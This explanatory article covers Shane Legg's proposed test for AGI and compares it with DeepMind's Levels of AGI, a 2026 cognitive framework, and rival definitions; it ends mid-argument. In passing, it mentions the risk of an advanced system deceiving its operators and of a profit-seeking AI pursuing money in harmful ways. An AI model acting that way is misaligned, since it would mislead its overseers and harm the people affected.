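# Shane Legg's proposed test for artificial general intelligence

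## What Legg proposed

Shane Legg's test for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has two parts. First, a machine must match typical human performance on a large and varied collection of cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical tasks such as reasoning, remembering or learning a game. Then people try hard to find another cognitive task that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they find none, Legg would call the machine an AGI.

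Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and is its chief AGI scientist. He described the test in an interview in October 2023 and gave a fuller version in December 2025. The test is relevant to a current dispute about whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared that it had, and Legg replied that such announcements were premature, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

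### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud (1997). He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Few AI researchers noticed. A few years later, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher for whom Legg had worked, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on machines with broad, human-like abilities. Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates the exchange to "2002 or so", while Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues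 (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a DeepMind paper with Legg as its last author, put it in 2001. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the phrase lacked pizazz but was better than the other suggestions.

Legg meant "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as the name of a field of study. In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that people online soon began to ask when AGI would arrive. They were using the term for a kind of machine, and that use needed a definition, which Legg had not supplied. He now thinks that omission was perhaps a mistake.

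### The measure Legg moved away from

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this idea as a mathematical formula.

The setting is a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and so on. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a right guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. A cleverer agent would also keep count, and would switch its guess if the coins turned out to be biased. An agent's universal intelligence adds up how well it does in every such environment:

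Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over all environments μ in E

Here Υ is the score of the agent π, and an agent can be any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. An environment μ is a rule that fixes the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the environment on a fixed general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

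Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations should be preferred. Under this weighting, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low despite its superb play, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this way of weighting them.

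Legg gave his own complaints in a 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, when Dwarkesh Patel asked whether he still thought about intelligence in these terms. One is that no program can compute K. No general procedure can find the shortest description of an environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter knew this in 2007 and hoped that later work would approximate the score by testing agents on a sample of environments. Legg and Veness took up that work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

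The other complaint, about the reference machine, is more fundamental because better approximation would not fix it. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. A fixed addition is often harmless in theoretical work, but in this formula it appears in an exponent. If the simulating program is 20 bits long, the change can cut one environment's weight to about a millionth of its former value while leaving another's unchanged. Legg and Hutter granted that such a change can alter which of two agents ranks as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the reference machine was simple, but they had no principled way to choose the right machine, which leaves the measure with a free parameter. Legg told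 Patel that the problem remains unresolved.

If the weighting of tasks is up to us, Legg reasoned, it is natural to weight them by what is meaningful to us, and the obvious choice is human intelligence in a human-like environment. We know that human intelligence is possible because it exists, and that it is powerful because it has changed the world. A machine that matched it could do the cognitive work on which the economy runs, and its arrival would also matter to philosophy and history. Legg presents this as an argument about importance, and it does not show that human intelligence is the correct measure of intelligence in general.

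It is also a considerable reversal. In 2007 Legg and Hutter criticized a proposal to call a machine intelligent if it excelled at all the established tests of human intelligence. They wrote that such tests were "highly anthropocentric". Their more practical worry was that a computer might get a respectable IQ score using only a collection of separate routines for number sequences, verbal analogies and other stock questions, and be of hardly any use outside the test. By 2023 Legg had come to accept anthropocentrism. The collection of routines is still a problem for any fixed set of tests, and the second half of his own test addresses it.

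### The 2023 statement

Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of "cognitive things that people can typically do", and perhaps others. He told Patel that checking whether a machine meets this definition requires many different tests covering the full breadth of human cognition. He noted that benchmarks at the time left out whole areas, such as following streaming video. The tests also need a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tests, because a raw score means little without one. The machine must then reach the human level on every test.

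This fixed collection of tasks, or task battery, can never be complete, because people can do too many things to list. So Legg adds an adversarial search. After a machine passes the battery, people deliberately look for something that humans "can clearly, typically do" but the machine fails at. If they find nothing, Legg concludes that "we're probably there."

Legg says "probably" and concedes that people may still be able to do something the machine cannot, which nobody has found. If a real effort does not find it, he says, then "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI." A machine with such a hidden gap would not strictly meet his definition, but he is willing to call it an AGI anyway. He therefore separates meeting the definition from having evidence of meeting it. He and Hutter had drawn the same distinction in 2007 with an example from mathematics. A sequence of digits may pass every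 statistical test for randomness and still follow some deep pattern that the tests miss, so we can conclude only that it looks random as far as we can detect patterns.

Patel asked for a more concrete criterion, such as finishing the video game Minecraft or scoring 100% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. "There is no one thing that would do it," Legg replied. Machines already matched or exceeded people in some impressive categories, and doing so in one more would not have convinced him that a machine had general intelligence.

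### The 2025 version

On the DeepMind podcast, Legg called the threshold minimal AGI and distinguished it from a higher one, full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. This is the lowest level he would call AGI, because a machine below it still fails at things we expect of people, while a much higher bar would exclude many people. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as developing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Legg separates the two because building a machine with typical human abilities would not show that its makers know how to build one with extraordinary abilities. His test is for minimal AGI. Beyond full AGI is superintelligence, which he says he has tried several times to define but never to his satisfaction.

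The procedure also became stricter, or at least more explicit. Legg now describes a standard collection of perhaps thousands of tests, each with a known level of typical human performance. A machine that fails any of them is not an AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets "a month or two" to find a failure, and may examine the system's internals as well as question it from outside. One genuine failure disqualifies the machine. The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, describes the same two stages, with months of searching and access to every detail of the system.

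The new test differs most from the old formula in that any failure disqualifies a machine. Universal intelligence is a weighted sum, so a very good result in one environment can make up for a poor one in another. Current systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Under Legg's rule, a machine that speaks 150 languages still fails if it cannot do some ordinary thing that most adults can.

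Fry put several rival tests to him. One was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of some 2,500 difficult questions across many subjects. Another was whether a machine with a chef's training could cope in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a third was whether it could turn a given sum of money into a million dollars. Legg spoke longest about the money test and raised two problems with it. Many people would struggle to make the million, though nobody doubts that they have general intelligence, and a trading program might make it while being able to do nothing else.

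Legg also criticized fixed lists of tasks. He said that someone can build a system that does everything on the list, but it may still fail at basic things that almost anybody can do. This objection also applies to his own battery, even if it holds many thousands of tests, so the search for such failures is a necessary part of his proposal.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory enters a system for the test, and it is given 3,000 tasks, from summarising a phone call to spotting which of two cars in a photograph is actually larger. The pass mark for each task is the median result of a large group of adults. The system reaches the mark on all 3,000, and would have failed the test if it had missed even one.

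Twelve testers now have six weeks and access to the system's internals. They notice that it keeps recent instructions in a temporary store and has trouble overwriting them, which suggests a weakness to test. One of them makes up a card game. The high card wins each trick until somebody plays a seven, after which the low card wins until the next seven. Whoever wins a hand may add or cancel one rule. The system plays the first hands without a mistake. By the eighth, it is following rules that the players cancelled earlier, and it makes similar mistakes in nine games out of ten.

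This does not yet count as a failure in Legg's sense, because the game is new and has no human baseline. The testers therefore teach it to fifty adults, and forty-four of them are still playing correctly in the tenth hand. The task is cognitive, since the cards could just as well be on a screen, and people can typically do it, so the system is not a minimal AGI despite its 3,000 passes. If only six of the fifty had kept track of the rules, the result would not have counted against the system. Trouble only with shuffling the cards would not have counted either, because the test does not cover physical shortcomings.

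The laboratory might respond by training the system on thousands of rounds of this game until it plays perfectly. Legg does not say what should happen then. The sensible course would be to begin the search again with different games and different kinds of changing instructions, because the problem was not limited to this game. Legg expects people to stop arguing over the word AGI once they have systems that can, among much else, learn a card game their user has just invented.

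### What Legg leaves open

Legg described both versions of the test in conversation, and anyone who wanted to run it would have to settle many details. He speaks of "a team of people" without saying how many or with what skills, though psychologists who study human reasoning would probably look in different places from engineers who build language models. He presents his "month or two" as a guess and gives no budget for money, computing time or volunteers to supply new human baselines. He also names no referee to decide whether a proposed task is cognitive and whether people can typically do it, and a company judging its own product would have a conflict of interest.

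Legg's proposal also lacks a pass mark for each task. "Typical" could mean the median adult or a level that most adults reach, and the two can be far apart. Chance also affects the result, since current systems can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A machine that is good enough at all 3,000 tasks in the example, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each, would pass the whole battery only about 5% of the time if it had a single attempt at each task. The organisers would have to allow repeated attempts or tolerate occasional failures, and how generous they are would partly decide which machines count as AGI.

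## How the test relates to DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Legg had already worked on pass marks and comparison groups with seven colleagues at DeepMind. Their paper, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), with Legg as last author, proposed a scale called the Levels of AGI. They first posted it on 4 November 2023, days after Legg's interview with Patel. The paper contains almost the same test as Legg's, with a more forgiving pass rule and, for many tasks, a more demanding comparison group.

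### The scale

The scale rates AI systems on performance, or how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks on which they reach a given standard. Deep Blue had high performance and almost no generality. A system is rated general only if it reaches the standard on most non-physical tasks. These include metacognitive tasks, which involve monitoring and directing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

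| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
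| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet |

"Skilled" here means having the skill being tested. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English, and a Competent system must write at least as well as the median member of that group.

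The table's examples date from 2023, when Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. Their September 2025 revision renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but did not change the ratings, so the table does not reflect the abilities of systems in late 2026.

### Where Legg's definition fits

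Before building the scale, Morris and colleagues, including Legg himself, reviewed nine definitions and tests of AGI. They point out that Legg's definition, the fourth on the list, covers only non-physical tasks and is ambiguous about "what tasks?" and "which people?"

The levels compare AI systems with adults who have the relevant skill, but they specify the tasks only in outline. "Levels of AGI" recommends that an AGI benchmark cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity, among other things. It does not propose one, because the DeepMind team thought the work was too complex to do alone and needed other disciplines and organisations.

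Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI "probably the best catch-all" for many existing definitions, including Legg's. OpenAI's definition, which asks for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits better at the Exceptional level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were already AGIs because they could discuss and attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable, and placed this view at the Emerging level.

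Legg's later term "minimal AGI" therefore corresponds roughly to the Competent level. His "full AGI" has no exact counterpart. Among the feats he expects of it is producing a great new theory, which most physicists at the 99th percentile never do. But full AGI does not have to beat every human at everything, as a general system at level 5 would.

### The six principles

From the nine cases, Morris and colleagues drew six principles for defining AGI:

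1. Judge capabilities, and leave aside the processes behind them.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.
4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Use tasks that resemble real life and that people value, a property psychologists call ecological validity.
6. Describe the path to AGI, and not just one endpoint.

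Legg's test fits the first five principles well. It does not require a machine to be conscious or to think as people do. His testers may look inside the machine, but only to decide what to ask, since a failure still has to show up in what the machine does. A laboratory can run the whole test before release, without waiting for the machine to take over anyone's job, which law or public opinion might delay.

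Morris and colleagues' emphasis on metacognition goes further than anything Legg told Patel. They treat the ability to learn new tasks as essential to a general system, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. The invented card game in the previous section tests this ability.

Morris and colleagues also considered ecological validity in judging the money test that Fry later put to Legg. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the test, which gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues liked that the task was complicated and took many steps in the real world, but they thought profit was too narrow a measure. They also worried that a system aiming only at profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

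Legg's test fits the sixth principle poorly, because it gives a single yes or no.

### Nearly the same test

Like Legg, Morris and colleagues accept that no list of tasks can be complete, so they conclude that the benchmark must be a "living" one, with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. To show that a system has not reached a level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. If a system passes the benchmark, including the tasks testers have added, Morris and colleagues would grant it the level "for practical purposes". They accept that it might still fail some tasks, but think that at some point any undiscovered failures would be too specialised or unusual to matter.

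This is close to what Legg told Patel, including the appeal to practical purposes. Morris and colleagues also argue that the remaining failures should become more obscure as testing continues, a reason Legg did not spell out in the interview. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

Legg's 2025 procedure ends the search with a verdict after a month or two, whereas a living benchmark has no closing date. Any rating on a living benchmark is therefore provisional, and a system could in principle lose its level when somebody adds a new kind of task.

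### The pass rules compared

The biggest difference is that Legg's 2025 rule allows no failures, while Morris and colleagues expect a system to have to pass "a very high percentage" of tasks, but probably not 100%. Their reason is that individual people are also inconsistent across tasks, and we still regard them as generally intelligent. They leave the exact figure to later research.

This is in some tension with the paper's rule for denying a level. If finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to deny a level, a system that fails 1% of the tasks people can typically do should not get it. Perhaps the plural matters, and the rule allows a few failures but not many. In that case, the rule for denying a level depends on the same unspecified percentage as the rule for granting it.

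A system that passes 990 of 1,000 ordinary tasks is not an AGI under Legg's rule, so testers don't need to begin the adversarial search. Under the Levels of AGI, the result depends on the percentage of tasks that researchers eventually decide to require. The system would be a Competent AGI if they chose 95%, but would fall five tasks short if they chose 99.5%.

It also matters which ten tasks the system failed. They might be unrelated oddities, such as judging which of two tunes is sadder or reading a badly crumpled receipt, or they might be the only ten tasks in the collection that require learning a new rule from experience. The score is 99% either way, but the second system has a much more serious gap. Morris and colleagues saw this problem and asked whether certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory at some levels. Legg's rule makes every task compulsory, so it needs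 no such list, but it would exclude the system that fails ten oddities as well as the one that cannot learn new rules.

Competent AGI has the more demanding comparison group, so neither standard is harder in every respect. Legg's test compares a system with typical people, while Competent AGI compares it with adults who have the relevant skill. These groups are nearly the same for following a conversation, which almost every adult can do, but they differ for programming. Suppose 10% of adults can program. A system that programs badly has not failed at anything people typically do. To be Competent at programming, however, it must match the median programmer, who is better at it than about 95% of all adults. A system could therefore pass every one of Legg's ordinary tasks and still fall short of Competent AGI because it was a poor programmer, translator and accountant.

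Legg's test sets a threshold and the Levels of AGI describe a path because the two proposals have different purposes. Legg wanted to say when AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues also wanted to compare systems and match risks to abilities, and a single yes or no would be little help with that. For instance, they expect an Expert AGI to displace many workers, and they think the danger of a system deceiving its operators is most likely to appear at the Exceptional level or above.

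A scale can also give credit to a system with glaring faults. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert at making images because its pictures were better than most people can draw, even though it often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They gave that error as a reason not to rate it one level higher. Someone searching for failures, as Legg proposes, would have recorded the same error as a failure.

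The Levels of AGI scale labels the 2023 version of ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI", but Legg now uses "AGI" only for systems at the level of minimal AGI or above.

### The 2026 framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, again with Legg as last author, returned to the question of which tasks to use. Their framework is in effect a design for his task battery. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and switching between ways of thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. A long appendix breaks the faculties into specific abilities, from counting the objects in a picture to remembering to buy milk at the shop. It also includes forgetting, since outdated information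 can get in the way, as it did for the imaginary system that kept following cancelled card-game rules.

The evaluation has three stages:

1. Researchers test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and they should be held out, meaning that they stay private so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
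2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States.
3. The researchers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten results form its cognitive profile.

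This fills several of the gaps in Legg's spoken proposal. It provides for an outside referee and states who belongs in the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues also want every score to include an estimate of its uncertainty, partly to allow for chance variation in a system's answers. They also address the use of tools, which Legg did not discuss. A system that can search the internet may do well on a test of historical knowledge without remembering any history. They would test the system together with its built-in tools, give people the same tools, and decide the hard cases test by test.

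They do not say which profile would make a system an AGI. They say a system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

A good profile also doesn't guarantee that a system would pass Legg's battery, because each faculty gets one overall score. Suppose there are 40 perception tasks and the median person averages 90%. A system that scores 98% on 39 tasks and zero on counting objects averages about 96%, comfortably above the median, even though it cannot count. Burnell and colleagues mention simple averaging as only one way to combine results, and a more elaborate statistical model might treat the gap differently. But any overall score lets strengths make up for weaknesses to some extent.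 Legg's old formula also allowed this, but his test does not.

Neither the main text nor the appendix of Burnell and colleagues' paper includes an adversarial search, which would catch a system that cannot count. The paper does call for "further scrutiny" of a system at the 99th percentile on everything, because no sample of people captures the full range of human ability. That scrutiny concerns how the system compares with exceptional people, whereas Legg's search looks for ordinary things the system cannot do.

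### The competitions

The framework needed tasks that did not yet exist. On 17 March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, and entrants had a month.

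*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a winner in the executive functions track, as two sets of simple turn-based games. In one set, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. After spending five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, a Claude Haiku model wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building. In the other set, the player must work out which creatures beat which in battle. Five human testers found these games trivial, while some leading models struggled.

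That is the kind of failure Legg's searchers would look for, but the framework requires a large, representative sample, and five testers fall far short of that. zxsimon also worries that a score reflects the wording of the prompt as well as the model's ability. This matters a great deal if one failure can disqualify a system. Before counting a failure, testers would have to try other reasonable wordings, or they might reject a machine for misunderstanding the instructions.

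DeepMind had planned to announce the results on 1 June. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the trade blog nocode.tech, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also relays complaints from users of the forum Hacker News that another grand prize winner was obviously AI-generated. These complaints are a reason to want the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues recommended, though they do not establish that the entry was a bad test.

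DeepMind came closer to an adversarial search in a separate project that November. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, introduced a set of 544 prompts that test whether models are reliable on easy questions. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that the questions come in groups of four variants, and that a model gets full credit only if it answers all four correctly on repeated attempts. This strict scoring is one way to address the problem of chance in Legg's test.

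The exam's accompanying public contest, open until 15 December 2026, offers $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Entrants look for ordinary failures, much as Legg proposed, but they search across many models, and the outcome doesn't determine whether any system counts as an AGI. Rojas expects the winning questions to shape later versions of the exam, which would make it a small living benchmark. For use in Legg's test, each question would also need a human baseline.

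## Which people should set the standard

Legg compares machines with typical people, since a lower bar would admit machines that fail at ordinary things and a much higher one would exclude many people. He said on the Google DeepMind podcast that a minimal AGI no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person. We would be surprised, for example, if a colleague watched a two-minute video and could not say what happened in it. But we don't doubt a colleague's general intelligence because she can't compose a symphony, so it would be odd to deny a machine's for that reason.

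Legg's choice also reflects his view of AGI as a point in history, when we have to put machines in roughly the same category as ourselves. Some people instead define AGI by its effects, such as faster economic growth. Legg concedes that reaching AGI in his sense need not revolutionise the world, since the typical person is not a Mozart or an Einstein. Anyone who mainly wants to know when AI will transform the economy may need a different standard.

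### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks Legg's standard is too low. In 2023 Legg wrote on X that AGI meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" within the usual human range, and that AGI was not far off. He added that some people now wanted a standard that most humans would not meet, and that this showed how much progress AI had made.

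In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Marcus compared Legg's standard to a basketball rim lowered from ten feet to seven. He was answering the post on X, not the podcast with Patel. A reader's comment under the essay mentions an upcoming talk on 10 October, so Marcus probably wrote the essay before Patel released the interview on 26 October. The essay does not discuss the adversarial search.

About 18 months earlier, Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI, which he defined as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. He says he asked Legg about this definition at the time and that there was no controversy. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus also says he consulted Legg and Goertzel when he drew up his criteria. The evidence that Legg accepted the definition is therefore Marcus's own account.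 Even if that account is right, "comparable to human intelligence" does not specify which humans. The bet was clearer, because two of its five tasks were beyond ordinary untrained people. Legg could have accepted the definition without accepting a standard above ordinary untrained people.

Marcus's best-known argument here compares AGI to a calculator. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely more accurate than the average person, or than even the best person, because we expect it to be right every time. Marcus writes that an AGI should do what we ask when it can, and correctly identify and decline what it can't do.

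We expect perfect arithmetic from calculators, which have no general intelligence, and an accountant who gets a long multiplication wrong on paper is still generally intelligent. A company choosing payroll software can require perfect arithmetic without making it part of the definition of AGI.

Marcus's broader worry about reliability is more serious, though Legg's test covers much of it. A human baseline can include how often people get something right. If adults summarising a page of text invented a fact once in 500 attempts, and a machine did so once in 20, the machine would fall below the human level and fail. People also typically admit ignorance, at least on everyday subjects, so testers could include that too. Marcus's standard is clearly higher only where people are unreliable, as at long multiplication. Even there, the difference shrinks if people and machines get the same tools,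 as DeepMind recommends in its 2026 framework, because an adult with a calculator is nearly always right.

We still have good reason to want more than typical human reliability from a machine before we depend on it. One model may keep the books of a million firms and make the same mistake in all of them, whereas a careless bookkeeper affects only a few clients. Legg could accept this without changing his definition, because it is a reason for caution about using the machine.

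Legg's later distinction between minimal and full AGI answers part of the objection. People who think typical performance is too low a standard can use full AGI instead, which also requires exceptional feats. But even for full AGI, Legg does not require the machine to be more reliable than people at ordinary work.

The distinction between minimal and full AGI also doesn't stop people from dropping the word "minimal". Marcus feared that a low bar would let big technology companies declare victory too early. Even Legg does not always use the qualified terms. In September 2026 he, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their launch essay defined AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Read strictly, that definition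 is closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI.

### Educated adults and skilled professionals

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

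| Ability (each worth 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
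| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now old, so the scores don't show how the systems of late 2026 would perform, but they do illustrate how the measure works. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A system with no marks for memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 90%, which sounds very close to AGI, though it could not retain anything it learned. The 100% threshold would still exclude it, as would Legg's test.

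The education requirement makes this standard harder than Legg's in places. Sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the mathematics includes calculus. Most adults would struggle with these, so a machine could get them wrong and still pass Legg's test.

In another respect the standard is easier, because it has no adversarial search. Hendrycks and colleagues specify types of task rather than fixed questions, so testers can write their own, but only within the ten abilities. Psychologists designed most tests of this kind to measure differences between people, and a task that every adult gets right is useless for that purpose. Those are the tasks on which a machine's failure would be most surprising. Hendrycks and colleagues include some, such as asking what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, but no list will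 include them all.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a Turing-AGI Test that uses skilled professionals as the standard. The machine gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of remote work, which the machine doesn't see in advance. It might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

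Ng chose this bar because the public takes AGI to mean a machine that can do most or all knowledge work. When companies use the term for something less, people make bad decisions. He has seen high school students avoid certain fields because they think AGI will soon make those fields pointless, and chief executives misjudge what AI will be able to do in a year or two. If AGI announcements influence such choices, it makes sense to use the term the way the people making those choices understand it.

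A single run of Ng's test covers far less than Legg's test does. Keeping the job secret discourages developers from preparing for one particular job, but the judge still sees the machine do only one. A machine that could do 90% of remote jobs would have a 90% chance of passing if the judge picked a job at random. Its chance of passing 20 randomly chosen jobs in a row would be about 12%. Ng does not say how many runs a machine would need to pass.

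The difference between a skilled professional and a typical person may also be smaller than it looks. Most adults could learn call centre work, and Ng's example includes training. Legg similarly told Fry that we expect new employees to learn, not to know everything when they arrive, and he named learning over an extended period as a weakness of AI systems in 2025. The two standards differ much more if the judge chooses tax law, which few people could learn in several days.

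### The claim that AGI is already here

Others think Legg asks too much. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, they argue that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual human has either. It also does not require a human-like mind or superintelligence. Chen, a philosopher, told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

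Legg's argument against a high bar can also be used against his rule that a machine must have no gaps. We don't deny that somebody has general intelligence because he can't read a map or remember faces. Chen and colleagues make the same argument about errors. Language models make things up, but people have false memories and biased judgment, and we don't disqualify them for it.

Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of achievement that count as evidence of general intelligence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans make. They judge that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they say we assess people's general intelligence the same way.

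The weakness is that the same achievement can be much better evidence about a person than about a machine. A teenager who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly follow a film and learn a card game, so we don't need to check. We can't assume this of a machine with very uneven capabilities. Legg's test checks these ordinary abilities directly.

Two replies dispute the use of the term AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because someone can accept that a machine's intelligence is general in some ordinary sense without accepting that it meets Legg's definition of AGI. Benjamin Todd takes such a position in *Do we already have AGI?*, calling current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI".

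Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI downwards. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, citing Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence. They think current systems still lack flexibility, generality and reliability. They may be right about current systems, but the history supports their accusation less well than they suggest. Legg left the term undefined when he proposed it, and the 2007 formula gives a score with no pass mark, so there was no original threshold to lower.

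Other claims that AGI has arrived rely on different definitions. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, reported in January 2026 that the policy writer Dean Ball considered Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, or at least AGI by OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work. She disagreed. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from that February, used the abilities its author would have expected of an AGI in 2018, including novel reasoning and planning. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Huang and Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold when they made their announcements in September. Without one, readers can't tell whether the two disagree with Legg about what the machine can do or only about what "AGI" means.

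### Why few people would pass

Chen and colleagues are right that a rule against gaps can exclude people. Suppose there are ten mental abilities and the pass mark for each is the median, so half of all people pass each one. If the abilities were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power) would pass all ten.

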